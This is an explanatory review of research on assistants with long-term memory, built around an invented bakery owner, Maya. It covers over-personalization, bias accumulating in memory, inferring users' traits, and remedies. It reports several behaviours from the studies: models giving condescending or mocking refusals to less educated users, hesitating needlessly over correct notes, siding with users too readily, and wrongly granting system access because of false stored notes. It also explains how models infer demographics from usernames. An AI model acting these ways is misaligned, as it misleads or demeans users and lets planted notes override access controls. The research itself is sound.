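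Their remedy, Self-ReCheck, has a model examine each retrieved note separately and discard it if it wouldn't help with the question. With Qwen3-8B, this raised scores by 29% on average and also slightly improved recall of facts about the user. The five memory methods had averaged about 39 points with that model, so a 29% gain would bring them to about 50, still well below the 74 the model scored without memory.

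### Judging whether a preference applies

A stored note can match the topic of a request and still be unsuitable to use. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, give the example of someone who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help them sleep. A search for notes about music would find the preference, but following it would keep them awake.

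Their benchmark, RPEval, pairs requests with stored preferences and tests whether a model can tell what to do with each one. The right choice may be to ignore the preference, to let it support a more general answer, or to let it dominate. Human annotators checked the 953 test cases. The models' instructions told them to consider whether the preference applied, yet they did badly when it didn't:

| Correct use of the preference | People | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
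|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 86% | 6% | 38% | 28% | 12% |
| Support | 100% | 84% | 78% | 34% | 58% |
| Dominate | 98% | 24% | 82% | 96% | 82% |

Feng and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1, but the small Qwen model did worst. But with three to eight irrelevant preferences at once, GPT-5 never rejected all of them, while the Qwen model did so 12% of the time. Four models from three developers are too few to establish a trend, though they show that greater ability hasn't solved the problem.

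The proposed remedy, RP-Reasoner, treats the request itself as a cue to what the user wants:

P(intent | request, notes) ∝ P(request | intent, notes) × P(intent | notes)

The first factor on the right is the probability that a person with these notes and this intent would have worded the request this way. If Maya wanted her psychology course to shape a notice about opening hours, she would probably have mentioned it, so a request that leaves it out is evidence that she doesn't want it to. The method raised accuracy by about 35% and fixed nearly 80% of a set of failures from a commercial assistant. It can't detect a false note because it assumes the notes are true.

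### Prejudice that builds up in memory

Stored remarks can affect third parties as well. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, simulated 100 exchanges between a user and an assistant with memory. The user asked ordinary test questions, but in some runs up to 30% of them came inside a prejudiced story, such as one that blamed a setback at work on a particular group. Every 20 exchanges, the researchers had the assistant rate invented people who were identical except for a trait such as race, age or religion. They measured bias by how widely the groups' average ratings differed:

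bias = √[ (1/K) × Σ (group average − overall average)² ]

K is the number of groups, and a bias of zero means that every group received the same average rating.

Across six models and three memory systems, the bias tended to grow as the stories accumulated, but by widely varying amounts. When 30% of questions included a story, DeepSeek-V3.1's bias rose by 5.65 points on a 100-point scale over 80 exchanges with the memory system Mem0, but by only 1.72 with Letta. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash stayed fairly stable. So did the small Llama 3.2 3B, perhaps because it makes less use of its context.

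Prejudice against one kind of group also affected ratings of other kinds. When all the stories concerned a single trait, bias rose in 70.19% of the comparisons involving a different trait. Random variation alone would raise it in about half of them, so bias spread less than it might appear from that figure. Stories about age tended to reduce the other biases.

The prejudice in this experiment came from the user, was stored in memory, and then affected unrelated decisions. Similarly, Maya might complain that one older employee at the bakery is slow with the till, and months later her assistant might mark down older applicants.

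### What users gain from memory

The clearest benefit of memory is that people don't have to repeat themselves. In the 100 PersistBench tests where notes were needed, the median model failed to make full use of them only 16.5% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 failed 2% of the time. How well a model used the notes it needed was only weakly related to how well it avoided misusing notes, so a developer can't assume that improving one will improve or damage the other.

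Crude attempts to prevent misuse can remove most of the benefit. Pulipaka and colleagues passed on only notes worded similarly enough to the request. As they raised the required similarity to 60%, leakage fell from 50% to zero, but failures to use helpful notes rose from 20% to 97%. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept all the notes and grouped them by area of life, which avoided most of that loss but reduced leakage much less.

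Memory can also make answers more accurate. When the user in Bensal and colleagues' conversations held a correct belief, models that had been wrong switched to the right answer on 72% to 87% of moral questions and 38% to 43% of scientific ones. The moral figures rest on few cases, since the models rarely got those questions wrong. These corrections also reflect the same readiness to follow the user that caused the errors.

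Evidence about how people feel is more mixed. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an assistant about relationships daily for five days. The assistant received summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a questionnaire-based profile for another, and no personal information for a third. Changes in how competent, useful and close the assistant seemed came mainly from repeated use, not personalisation. Five days of general advice may be a poor test of memory, because the assistant could often give a sensible answer without it. Akbulut and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which users preferred models fine-tuned on their preferences to models with no personalisation and to models that only received information about them in the prompt.

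The gains are therefore most convincing for requests that depend on a specific fact. For example, an assistant that remembered the bakery's name and opening hours would help Maya write a notice to her customers.

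## How accurate guesses about expertise and personality are, and what they change

Models often guess people's attributes correctly from ordinary text, and an assistant's guesses about Maya would do little harm if they were nearly always right. An assistant that could tell how much psychology she knows could also explain an idea at her level without questioning her first. The research on accuracy covers strangers on social media and LinkedIn as well as chatbot users, but the research on how a trait changes an answer is almost all about users.

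### What models can infer from ordinary text

In *The Neighborhood*, Yu, Símon and Wilson (2026) gave GPT-4o single Reddit posts and asked for the writer's gender and age group. In a sample of 100 posts, it got the gender right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip, and picked the right age group out of five 41% of the time. The researchers then had more than 250 people use a simulated social network, and a model's guesses tended to be more accurate for people who had been more active on the network.

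Models that can browse the web can start with even less, just a username. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave two OpenAI models only the X usernames of 1,384 survey participants. The models looked up the accounts and guessed each person's age, gender, socioeconomic status and politics with what the researchers call moderate to high accuracy.

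Personality is harder to infer. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro two years of Facebook posts from 1,214 Italian users and compared the models' estimates with the users' own answers to a ten-question personality test. The correlation was 0.31 for openness, 0.27 for extraversion, 0.24 for agreeableness, 0.23 for conscientiousness and 0.18 for neuroticism (a tendency to worry). *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), an earlier study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, reports a similar average correlation of 0.29.

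If the scores follow bell curves, a correlation *r* can be turned into the chance that someone whom the model rates above average really is above average:

chance = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

For the Italian users, this chance runs from about 56% for neuroticism to 60% for openness. That is slightly better than a coin flip for any one person, though the advantage over guessing is clear across a thousand people. The models' true accuracy may be somewhat higher, because two questions per trait measure personality only roughly.

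The two models agreed with each other much more than with the users. Their estimates correlated at 0.58 for neuroticism and 0.83 for extraversion. A second model's agreement is therefore weak evidence that a guess is right, since both may have learned the same associations from similar text.

Models also agree closely with other people's impressions. In Cao and Kosinski (2024), *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities*, GPT-4's ratings of 226 public figures correlated at 0.76 to 0.87 with the average ratings of 600 people. But as with the fictional characters, these correlations measure agreement with shared impressions, and GPT-4's training data probably included a good deal about these figures. Nobody has written about Maya's personality, so her case is more like that of the Facebook users.

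### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is the share of guesses that are right. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches that share. If a well-calibrated model makes many guesses with 60% confidence, about 60% of them will be right.

The 76% for gender shows how the two can come apart. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of the posts contain a strong sign of the writer's gender, such as a mention of being pregnant, while the others contain only weak signs, such as an interest in cars:

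| Posts | Share of posts | Guesses that are right | Gap if the model states each guess as fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong sign | 40% | 97% | 3 points |
| Weak sign | 60% | 62% | 38 points |
| All | 100% | 76% | 24 points |

A model that writes "possibly" whenever the sign is weak would be no more accurate than one that states the same guesses as fact, but readers could tell which guesses to doubt. Attaching 76% confidence to every guess wouldn't help much either, because that figure would be right on average but too low for strong signs and too high for weak ones. "Studied psychology for a year" is a weak sign of expertise, so a model's average accuracy on all kinds of text is a poor guide to whether it is right about Maya.

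Correlations are even less informative about calibration. If a model raised its estimate of everyone's conscientiousness by a full point, the correlation with their true scores would stay the same, but the model would now rate many careless people as careful.

Base rates also affect accuracy. Yu and colleagues trained a model much smaller than GPT-4o on labelled Reddit posts. It identified the right age group 66% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-4o, probably because it had learned how old Reddit users tend to be, while GPT-4o had to guess. Maya's assistant also has to guess the base rates.

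An experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues suggests that models rely on names and profile pictures when they have little other evidence. The researchers set up 48 invented X accounts with 30 posts each, but X suspended 21 of them, leaving 27. Relying on names and pictures biased the models' guesses about gender and politics for these accounts. The biases largely disappeared with the real survey participants, whose accounts were more active. Twenty-seven accounts are too few to be conclusive, but Maya's fourteen words give a model even less evidence than these accounts did.

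### Ratings from 406 LinkedIn profiles

People choose what to put in a LinkedIn profile, as Maya did with her biography. For *In the Blink of an AI*, Härtel gave 406 profiles to Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, and asked it to rate each owner's intelligence, narcissism and five broad personality traits. Härtel did this twice to see whether the ratings would stay the same, then compared them with the owners' test scores.

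The correlation between the first and second ratings was as high as 0.81 for traits that are easy to observe, but as low as 0.31 for less visible ones. At 0.31, much of a rating depends on which run produced it. This noise also limits accuracy because, by a standard result in test theory, a measure's correlation with the truth can't exceed the square root of its reliability. For a reliability of 0.31, that limit is about 0.56.

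Consistent ratings weren't necessarily accurate. The highest correlation with a test score was 0.24, for intelligence, followed by 0.20 for both openness and extraversion. Härtel found no convincing agreement with the tests for the less visible traits.

Suppose Copilot rated Maya in the top tenth for intelligence. If its ratings have a correlation of 0.24 with intelligence and both sets of scores are bell-shaped, the chance that she belongs there is about 19%. That is nearly double the base rate of 10%, so the rating is informative, but a reply that called her exceptionally intelligent would be wrong about four times in five.

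People do only a little better with this sort of evidence. In *Personality perception based on LinkedIn profiles*, raters' judgements of extraversion and self-presentation correlated at 0.24 to 0.29 with the profile owners' own ratings. So part of the problem is that a profile doesn't reveal much.

But LinkedIn profiles contain more information than Copilot extracted. Trained coders recorded 64 cues from the profiles of 406 LinkedIn users for Härtel, Schuler and Back, who then fitted a statistical model to predict the users' traits. According to PsyPost's *AI is surprisingly good at predicting narcissism based on LinkedIn profiles*, the model's predictions correlated at 0.41 with intelligence and 0.35 with narcissism. The comparison favours the statistical model because it had learned from other users' test scores, while Copilot had to rely on associations it already had.

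Härtel also reports that Copilot's ratings were too favourable, fell within too narrow a range, and didn't clearly separate one trait from another. A fourth fault was "cue overgeneralization", which presumably means letting a detail influence ratings of traits it has little bearing on. We would expect the last two faults if a model formed a single impression of a person and derived all the traits from it. They don't prove that Copilot did so, because a general tendency to flatter could also make the ratings for different traits rise together.

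### How much a user knows

In real conversations, an assistant can reveal a guess about a user's expertise through the difficulty of its answer, without stating the guess. *Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) examined 25,033 conversations with Bing Copilot from June 2024. GPT-4 Turbo read only the user's side of each conversation and classified the user as a novice, beginner, intermediate, proficient or expert. It then read only Copilot's side and judged what level of user the replies seemed to address.

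Copilot's replies seemed to address someone more expert than the user in 57.4% of conversations, someone less expert in 4.2%, and someone at the user's level in the remaining 38%. This comparison doesn't show whether Copilot overestimated users' expertise or made no estimate at all. It wrote at a proficient or expert level in 77% of conversations, and it may write that way for most people.

The users' levels of expertise are uncertain too. An expert in a hurry may type a short, plain question and look like a novice. Copilot's reply would then appear to overestimate them. GPT-4 Turbo labelled 64% of users as novices and under 2% as experts. If some of the users it labelled novices knew more than their questions showed, the true rate of overestimation would be below 57.4%.

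Palta and colleagues also had a model score each user's satisfaction from the conversation. Satisfaction was lower when the user knew more than the reply assumed, and it was negative on average once the user was one level above Copilot's answers. These relationships were weak. The gap between the user's level and Copilot's explained 11% of the variation in satisfaction, and underestimating the user explained 3%. The correlation between the gap and satisfaction was −0.29 for complex tasks and close to zero for simple ones.

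Answers pitched above the user's level were not linked to a similar drop in satisfaction. Users at all levels generally seemed more satisfied with proficient or expert answers. They wrote more when Copilot's level matched their own, but a longer conversation can reflect either interest or confusion. All these results are correlations, so the answers may not have caused the differences in satisfaction.

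A user can also be satisfied with an explanation without understanding it. If Maya received one written for a psychologist, she might be impressed by it and still misapply it. A developer who relied on satisfaction scores would then have little reason to correct the assistant, since overestimating her knowledge would lower the scores less than underestimating it.

### Estimating expertise one question at a time

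In *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026), forty students of chemistry, computer science or business used a chatbot for tasks in all three fields and rated their own expertise on the same five-step scale for each of the 1,270 questions they typed. GPT-4.1 then estimated that rating from the question's wording and from how the student had typed it, including pauses, speed and use of the backspace key.

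The researchers measured how many levels the estimate was from the student's rating, on average:

| Method | Average error in levels |
|---|---|
| Method based on Palta and colleagues | 1.31 |
| Best of four earlier methods | 1.16 |
| Always answering "novice" | 0.95 |
| Typing alone | 0.79 |
| Wording alone | 0.49 |
| Wording and typing | 0.40 |

The third row isn't in *ExPerT*, but it follows from the number of questions at each level:

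(0 × 651 + 1 × 245 + 2 × 209 + 3 × 120 + 4 × 45) / 1,270 = 0.95

All four earlier methods did worse than always answering "novice". Park and colleagues report that their method reduced the error by 65.7% compared with the best of the four. Compared with always answering "novice", the reduction is 58%.

Wording alone brought the error down to 0.49, so most of the improvement didn't depend on typing. The examples in the prompt may have helped more. GPT-4.1 received ten of each student's other questions with their self-ratings, so it could learn how modestly or generously they judged themselves. An assistant talking to Maya for the first time has no such examples.

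The students also rated two answers to each question, one ordinary and one written for their level. The ordinary answers averaged 3.71 out of 5 and the tailored ones 4.36. However, the chatbot tailored its answers to the level each student had reported, not to the model's estimate. The result is good evidence that knowing a user's level improves answers, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit would remain if the model guessed wrong.

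More than half of the questions had a rating of "novice", although Park and colleagues had recruited every student for their background in one of the three fields. Expertise therefore depends on the question as well as the person. After a year of psychology, Maya might know a lot about memory but nothing about psychotherapy, so an estimate that was accurate in one conversation could be wrong in the next.

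### Worse answers for some users

Researchers usually test how an assumed trait changes a model's answer by stating the trait outright. This lets them control the trait, but it skips the step where the model infers it from a cue.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, placed a short first-person biography before multiple-choice questions. The biographies varied in education, fluency in English and country of origin. The models date from early 2024, so the results are history and not a guide to current assistants. These are the percentages of correct answers to 1,000 science questions in one of the experiments:

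| Model | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed. Claude did a little worse for the less educated American and far worse for the less educated Iranian, so the two traits together had a much larger effect than either alone. Llama did badly with all four biographies, and almost as badly for the educated American as for the less educated Iranian. But with biographies adapted from those of real PhD students, it answered 89% to 91% of the same questions correctly, about as many as with no biography. With less educated versions of those biographies, it answered only 74% to 77% correctly. The content of the biography therefore affected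 Llama's accuracy, but the stated level of education can't explain all of its results.

Claude also refused to answer nearly 11% of questions from less educated users who weren't native speakers, compared with 3.6% without a biography. Refusals counted as failures to answer correctly, so they account for part of its lower accuracy. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's responses to less educated users and in under 1% of those to highly educated users.

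Some of the biographies were caricatures. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had asked GPT-4 to write one set as someone "very uneducated", and some of Claude's replies imitated broken English, as if the exchange were role-play. The researchers expect similar effects when users reveal their background less directly, but they did not test this.

### Changes in reasoning and advice

More recent experiments use dilemmas with no single right answer instead of exam questions. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 422 questions about work, money, health and similar matters. Three annotators had agreed that the answer to each shouldn't depend on who was asking. The researchers then put a statement about the user, such as their age, occupation or disability, in front of the question.

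They compared the model's written reasoning with and without the statement. Another model labelled each step by the kind of value it appealed to, such as preventing harm or respecting personal feelings. One of their two drift scores is

drift = fewest mismatches when the two sequences are lined up in order / steps in the longer sequence

Suppose a model reasons about a dispute at work by weighing practical, then protective, then social considerations. After it learns that the user keeps bees, it weighs practical, then personal, then social ones. One of the three steps has changed, so the drift is 0.33.

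All ten kinds of attribute changed the reasoning more than meaningless filler did in all four models. The average shift on the researchers' other score was 0.77 to 0.90 standard deviations for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.35 to 0.49 for GPT-OSS-120B. Being transgender and having a disability usually had the largest effects. Education, the attribute closest to Maya's year of psychology, tended to have one of the smaller effects.

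A change in reasoning isn't necessarily harmful. Fang and colleagues found that the final answers often remained plausible, though people rated them as less helpful and more distracted. They treat the drift scores as warning signs, not direct evidence of harm. A model's written reasoning may also differ from what determined its answer.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared the answers 13 models gave with no personal information, with a user profile, with retrieved conversations, and with both. Personal information worsened the average scores by 45.9% for irrelevant personal references, 61.7% for siding with the user, and 41.7% for what the researchers call preference narrowing.

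Preference narrowing means that a reply leaves out options the user would have found useful. To measure it, the researchers pooled the answers to 100 requests for advice across 50 invented users, which gave about 20 options per request. They then marked which options would be useful to each user and counted how many a personalised reply included. They also checked whether the omissions were linked to a particular attribute:

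exclusion gap = share of useful options omitted for users with the attribute − share omitted for other users

For example, Maya might ask how to cope with stress. Among users who would benefit from counselling, a model might fail to mention it to 40% of those with a background in psychology but only 10% of the rest, a gap of 30 percentage points. Maya would have no way of noticing the omission, because the reply would contain no false statement about her.

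The percentages from this study don't measure how often ordinary replies go wrong, because the researchers wrote the past conversations to induce errors. Their topics were close to the question, but they contained no information that would help answer it. As in the other experiments, the models also received the users' attributes in plain words.

### Names, labels and past conversations

Stating an attribute may affect a model very differently from hinting at it. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of conveying a user's age, gender or race to seven models. Four used either a name or an explicit statement, placed in either the developer's instructions or the user's message. The other two used past conversations, one set written by real people and the other by a model. The tasks included medical and legal advice, salary recommendations,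 judging who was at fault in a quarrel, and writing about political issues.

Across the study's more than 10 million replies, the results for any two cues were strongly correlated (0.91 to 0.96). A researcher who saw only these correlations might conclude that the choice of cue hardly matters.

Differences between groups of users depended heavily on the cue. Weeber and colleagues tested for such differences in 24 combinations of task and attribute. They found significant differences in 20 when the user's message stated the attribute, in 9 when the cue was real past conversations, and in only 1 when it was a name in the developer's instructions. At the threshold they used, chance alone would produce a false positive about once in every four sets of 24 tests, so a single positive result is weak evidence of any effect.

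Which groups differed also depended on the cue. Real conversations produced differences in nine cases, and in only two of those did any other cue produce exactly the same ones. For the quarrels and the political writing, the difference between Black and white users sometimes reversed direction when the researchers stated the user's race instead of using past conversations. The researchers used only five conversations for each group and didn't control their topics, so some of these differences may come from what the users talked about.

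Weeber and colleagues suggest that models treat an explicit statement as a sign that the user wants a personalised answer. If so, studies that state a user's education or disability probably exaggerate what happens when a model has to infer it. Maya's biography explicitly states her year of study but leaves the model to infer her expertise. It also appears in her own message, where cues had the strongest effects. The experiment didn't include education, so it can't show whether the stated year or the inferred expertise matters more.

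Names are a more natural cue, because chatbots often store them. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), defines first-person fairness as fairness towards the user rather than towards a third party such as a job candidate. Changing only the user's name measurably changed the distribution of ChatGPT's answers. The researchers point out that a name is not a reliable guide to someone's demographic group, which is an argument against adapting answers to it.

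The finding is compatible with the experiment by Weeber and colleagues, in which names had almost no effect, because a large enough sample can reveal differences too small to matter in any one conversation. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* argues that such differences could still reinforce stereotypes across ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, even if no single user notices them.

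## Ways to reduce over-inference

When an assistant credits Maya with expertise in psychology, it makes a guess, writes it down and perhaps stores it. Developers can intervene at each step. The easiest intervention is an instruction that the model reads before it answers. Almost all the evidence on remedies concerns users, not third parties.

### Telling the model not to guess

In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 questions that revealed nothing about the person asking, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?" They told each model to work out the asker's gender, race, income, education and whether the asker lived in a city or the countryside. Each attribute had two options, and the right response was always to decline to choose.

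GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined to. A model inferred from a question about a cruise that the asker was a woman, because she was planning ahead, and well off, because cruises cost money. Overall, the models tended to guess that people were white, affluent, highly educated and living in cities, and most models tended to guess that they were men.

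The researchers then added an instruction not to make assumptions "based on stereotypes, generalizations, or vague language" and to answer "Unknown" when there were no clear clues. Guesses about gender and race almost disappeared. Guesses about education, the attribute closest to Maya's year of psychology, persisted most. Claude 3.5 Haiku guessed about income and location more than the other models did. Panda and colleagues show these reductions only in a chart, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

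Some of the improvement may have come from offering "Unknown" as an answer. The original prompt told models to pick the best option and didn't mention declining, so a model that guessed was partly following instructions. The test also can't show whether the new instruction makes models too cautious, because declining was always correct. Given Maya's biography, a model that answered "Unknown" about her education would be ignoring something she had said.

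It is also unclear how much the instruction would improve ordinary replies, where nobody asks the model to describe the user. GPT-4.1 mini attributed 157 of the questions to men under the original prompt, and its ordinary answers to those questions were slightly closer in meaning to answers it wrote for a man than to those it wrote for a woman. The test of the new instruction counted only explicit guesses, so this smaller effect may remain under the new instruction. General warnings can also fail because they give the model no information about the individual, as happened when Bang and colleagues reminded models that people hold mixed views.

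Caution has a measurable cost when the model has useful information about the user. Hannoon and colleagues tried several instructions on seven models with PersistBench, which tests both irrelevant and useful notes. These are the average failure rates:

| Instruction about the user's notes | Irrelevant notes affected the answer | Model failed to make good use of helpful notes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.2% | 23.3% |
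| Ignore notes unless clearly necessary | 28.1% | 31.6% |
| Detailed rules based on the benchmark's marking criteria | 42.6% | 22.0% |
| Wording optimised automatically | 56.2% | 19.4% |

On average, the strict instruction halved the influence of irrelevant notes but made models fail more often to use helpful ones. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, an extreme case, the instruction cut the influence of irrelevant notes from 64% to 4% but raised failures to use helpful ones from zero to 47%. The detailed rules balanced the two problems better, though they might do less well on tests they weren't written for. A developer would have to measure both kinds of failure on each model before relying on an instruction.

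### Asking instead of guessing

A model that avoids guessing still lacks the missing information about the user. It could ask, but only if it detects that something is missing. Litvak and Liu (2026) tested this in *The Severance Problem* with 30 requests for advice and 10 invented users. For each request, they listed facts that a good answer should use or ask about. For someone who wants to train for a marathon, these include current fitness and, more urgently, any heart condition.

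Their remedy is a form, added to the model's instructions, with six headings: the user's body, time, real-life consequences, history, roles and feelings. Anything the model hasn't been told appears on the form as unknown. Five models answered the requests with and without the form, and with and without a short profile of the user. GPT-5.2 then judged the answers. Averaged over the five models, the results were:

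| What the model received with the request | Missing facts mentioned | Answers with invented information | Usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 0.3% | 3.18 |
| Form | 4.5 | 0.1% | 3.07 |
| Profile | 1.6 | 6.5% | 3.64 |
| Profile and form | 3.3 | 2.7% | 3.44 |

The profile made answers more useful, but models invented more information and identified fewer gaps. Adding the form to the profile more than halved the share of answers with invented information, but lowered usefulness by 0.2 points. Neither the headings nor the "unknown" entries had the full effect alone.

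Litvak and Liu also tested whether asking the user questions makes later answers more useful. They used only Claude Sonnet 4 for this part, and software answered its questions from the user's full profile. In the second round, answers scored 3.67 for usefulness with both the profile and the form, compared with 3.61 with the profile alone. The gain is small, and the profile alone had scored 3.72 in the first round, before any questions. The reduction in invented information is therefore a better reason to use the form than the gain in usefulness. Real users may also ignore or resent the questions, and Litvak and Liu warn that a company could use the form as a checklist for collecting personal information.

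Whether to ask depends on how likely a guess is to be wrong and how much a mistake would cost. If *p* is the chance that the guess is right, a question is better when

(1 − *p*) × cost of a wrong guess > cost of the question

Suppose Maya wants to buy a psychology book and the assistant is 70% sure she needs an introductory one. If the wrong book would waste £20 and answering a question is about as much trouble as losing £1, the expected cost of guessing is £6, so the assistant should ask. If it is 70% sure she wants a notice in blue, it may as well guess, because she can change the colour in seconds.

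The assistant should ask a question only if the answer could change its reply. Maya's knowledge of psychology makes no difference to a notice about opening hours, so the assistant shouldn't ask about it or mention it.

### Checking a draft claim by claim

Some guesses will get into the draft anyway. A checker can look for them before the user sees the reply:

1. Split the draft into separate claims about the person, leaving aside advice and general facts.
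2. For each claim, copy the words from the input that best support it.
3. Read those words on their own and decide whether the claim follows.
4. Keep the claims that follow, soften those that are probable, and delete the rest.

Suppose that Maya has asked for a notice about new opening hours, and the assistant drafts this reply:

*With your expertise in psychology, you know that customers dislike surprises. As a busy bakery owner, you probably want a notice that people can read from the door. Put the new hours at the top in large type. Your regulars love your honey cakes, so mention that you'll still be selling them.*

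The third sentence is only advice. The other three contain seven claims about Maya:

| Claim | Closest evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| She has expertise in psychology | "studied psychology for a year" | Delete: a year of study is not expertise |
| She knows that customers dislike surprises | None | Delete |
| She owns a bakery | "runs a bakery" | Soften: she may manage it for someone else |
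| She is busy | "runs a bakery" | Delete: likely, but it adds nothing |
| She wants a notice that people can read from the door | Her request for a notice | Keep, with "probably" |
| She sells honey cakes | "keeps bees" | Soften: make it a condition |
| Her regulars love them | None | Delete |

The corrected reply would be:

*You probably want a notice that people can read from the door of the bakery. Put the new hours at the top in large type. If you sell anything made with your own honey, you could mention that too.*

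The checker could have changed the first claim to "you have studied some psychology", which is true but irrelevant to opening hours.

If a model copies its evidence word for word, ordinary software can confirm that the evidence exists. *MemBubble* (2026) requires the model to copy the evidence for stored memories from the user's message, character for character. But a genuine quotation may not support the claim. For example, Maya's biography contains the words "studied psychology for a year", which a careless checker might accept as proof of expertise.

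The third step is meant to catch this. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes a similar test for answers drawn from long texts. A model first cites the lines that support its answer, then answers the same question from those lines alone. About half of the citations failed because the answer changed.

The accuracy of the MirageBench judge gives a rough idea of how much a good checker could achieve. Suppose a reply contains 13 claims, six of them unsupported. A checker as accurate as the judge, which caught 90% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 1.2% of supported ones, would on average miss 0.6 of the six unsupported claims and delete 0.1 of the seven supported ones. The unsupported share would fall from 46% to about 8%. A checker for a real assistant would probably do worse, because the judge had only three short remarks to compare each claim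 with. Checking also takes extra computing time and delays the reply.

### Choosing a checker

The model that wrote the draft can also check it, but some models are far too lenient with their own work, as Sun and colleagues found with Qwen3-8B. A self-check may be enough for gift ideas, where a mistake does little harm, but a separate checker is worth using for a job reference, which a stranger will read as fact.

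A cheaper compromise is to give the same model only the claims and Maya's own words in a new conversation. It then can't treat the draft's phrase "your expertise" as further evidence. In the experiments on snowballing errors, GPT-4 recognised most of its own false claims when it was shown them in a new conversation.

Even a separate checker can be wrong if its rules are poor. In *HabitusMem* (2026), an invented user says they have got into jasmine tea, and later says they bought some as a birthday present for their sister. When Qwen and DeepSeek checked the same ten memories of this purchase, Qwen judged one correct and DeepSeek judged nine correct.

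Manual inspection found that all ten recorded the gift correctly. The marking rule rejected memories that presented the tea as the user's own interest, even though the user had also said they liked the tea. Developers should therefore compare a checker's decisions with human judgements before letting it delete anything.

### Sorting notes by area of life

Checking a reply doesn't correct the notes behind it, so the same mistake can return in the next conversation. One approach is to change how notes appear in the model's input. Self-ReCheck, the remedy tested on OP-Bench, discards notes that seem irrelevant to the question. Hannoon and colleagues instead kept all the notes and grouped them under headings such as health, education and employment.

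The most successful version let the model that sorted the notes add up to two headings of its own. This reduced the influence of irrelevant notes in all seven models, by an average of 8.8 percentage points, or about 16% of the average starting rate of 56.2%. In DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, the rate fell from 69% to 55%. The paper's summary gives the average reduction as "8.8%", but the results for individual models show that this means percentage points.

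Sorting the notes did not reduce usefulness on average, and failures to use helpful notes fell from 23.3% to 20.7%. With a fixed set of headings, the influence of irrelevant notes fell by only 5.7 points, and failures to use helpful ones rose slightly. Sorting costs at most about a cent per user for the sets of notes in the benchmark.

The headings did little to stop models from agreeing with users too readily. The average failure rate on those tests was 96.5% with an ordinary list and about 95% with headings. Sorting also can't correct a false note, and it might make one look more relevant. "Studied psychology for a year" would go under education, away from Maya's bakery, but the false note "Expert in psychology" could go under employment, which includes professional skills, and appear beside the bakery when she asks for a notice.

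### Labelling stated facts and guesses

Notes would be easier to correct if they showed where they came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what AI systems do, recommends that a memory system distinguish raw observations, extracted facts, inferred memories and revised ones. A simpler scheme for Maya could use three labels:

| Label | Example | What the assistant may do with it |
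|---|---|---|
| Stated | "Studied psychology for a year" | Repeat it where relevant |
| Inferred | "May still be interested in psychology" | Use it for suggestions, presented as a guess |
| Unsupported | "Expert in psychology" | Nothing: the system should not store it |

Dash and colleagues used a finer, five-step scale, from "directly stated" to "unsupported or contradicted", but only to audit notes that ChatGPT had already saved. Labels like these can reduce over-inference only if the model acts on them.

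In the experiments on access to a computer system, Kwon added a related label to some of the false notes, warning that nobody had verified them. Kwon also put the warning on correct notes, to see whether it would stop the model from making decisions that it should have made:

| Model | Wrongly granted access, no label | Wrongly granted access, with label | Needlessly referred the decision to someone else when a correct note had the label |
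|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% |

The label had a large effect on the two Claude models, but it also made them hesitate over correct notes. It had little or no effect on the other three models' mistakes. A stronger warning not to trust the note prevented wrong decisions, but only because the models stopped making decisions. When three of the models could also consult a reliable staff directory, they made no mistakes in either direction.

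Expressing doubt in the note's wording worked better than adding a separate label. When the note described the employee's role as recorded but never verified, none of the five models wrongly granted more than 1% of requests. However, most of them treated "reportedly" much like a plain statement of fact. For Maya, the safest note is probably her own phrase, "studied psychology for a year", because its limits are clear without a label.

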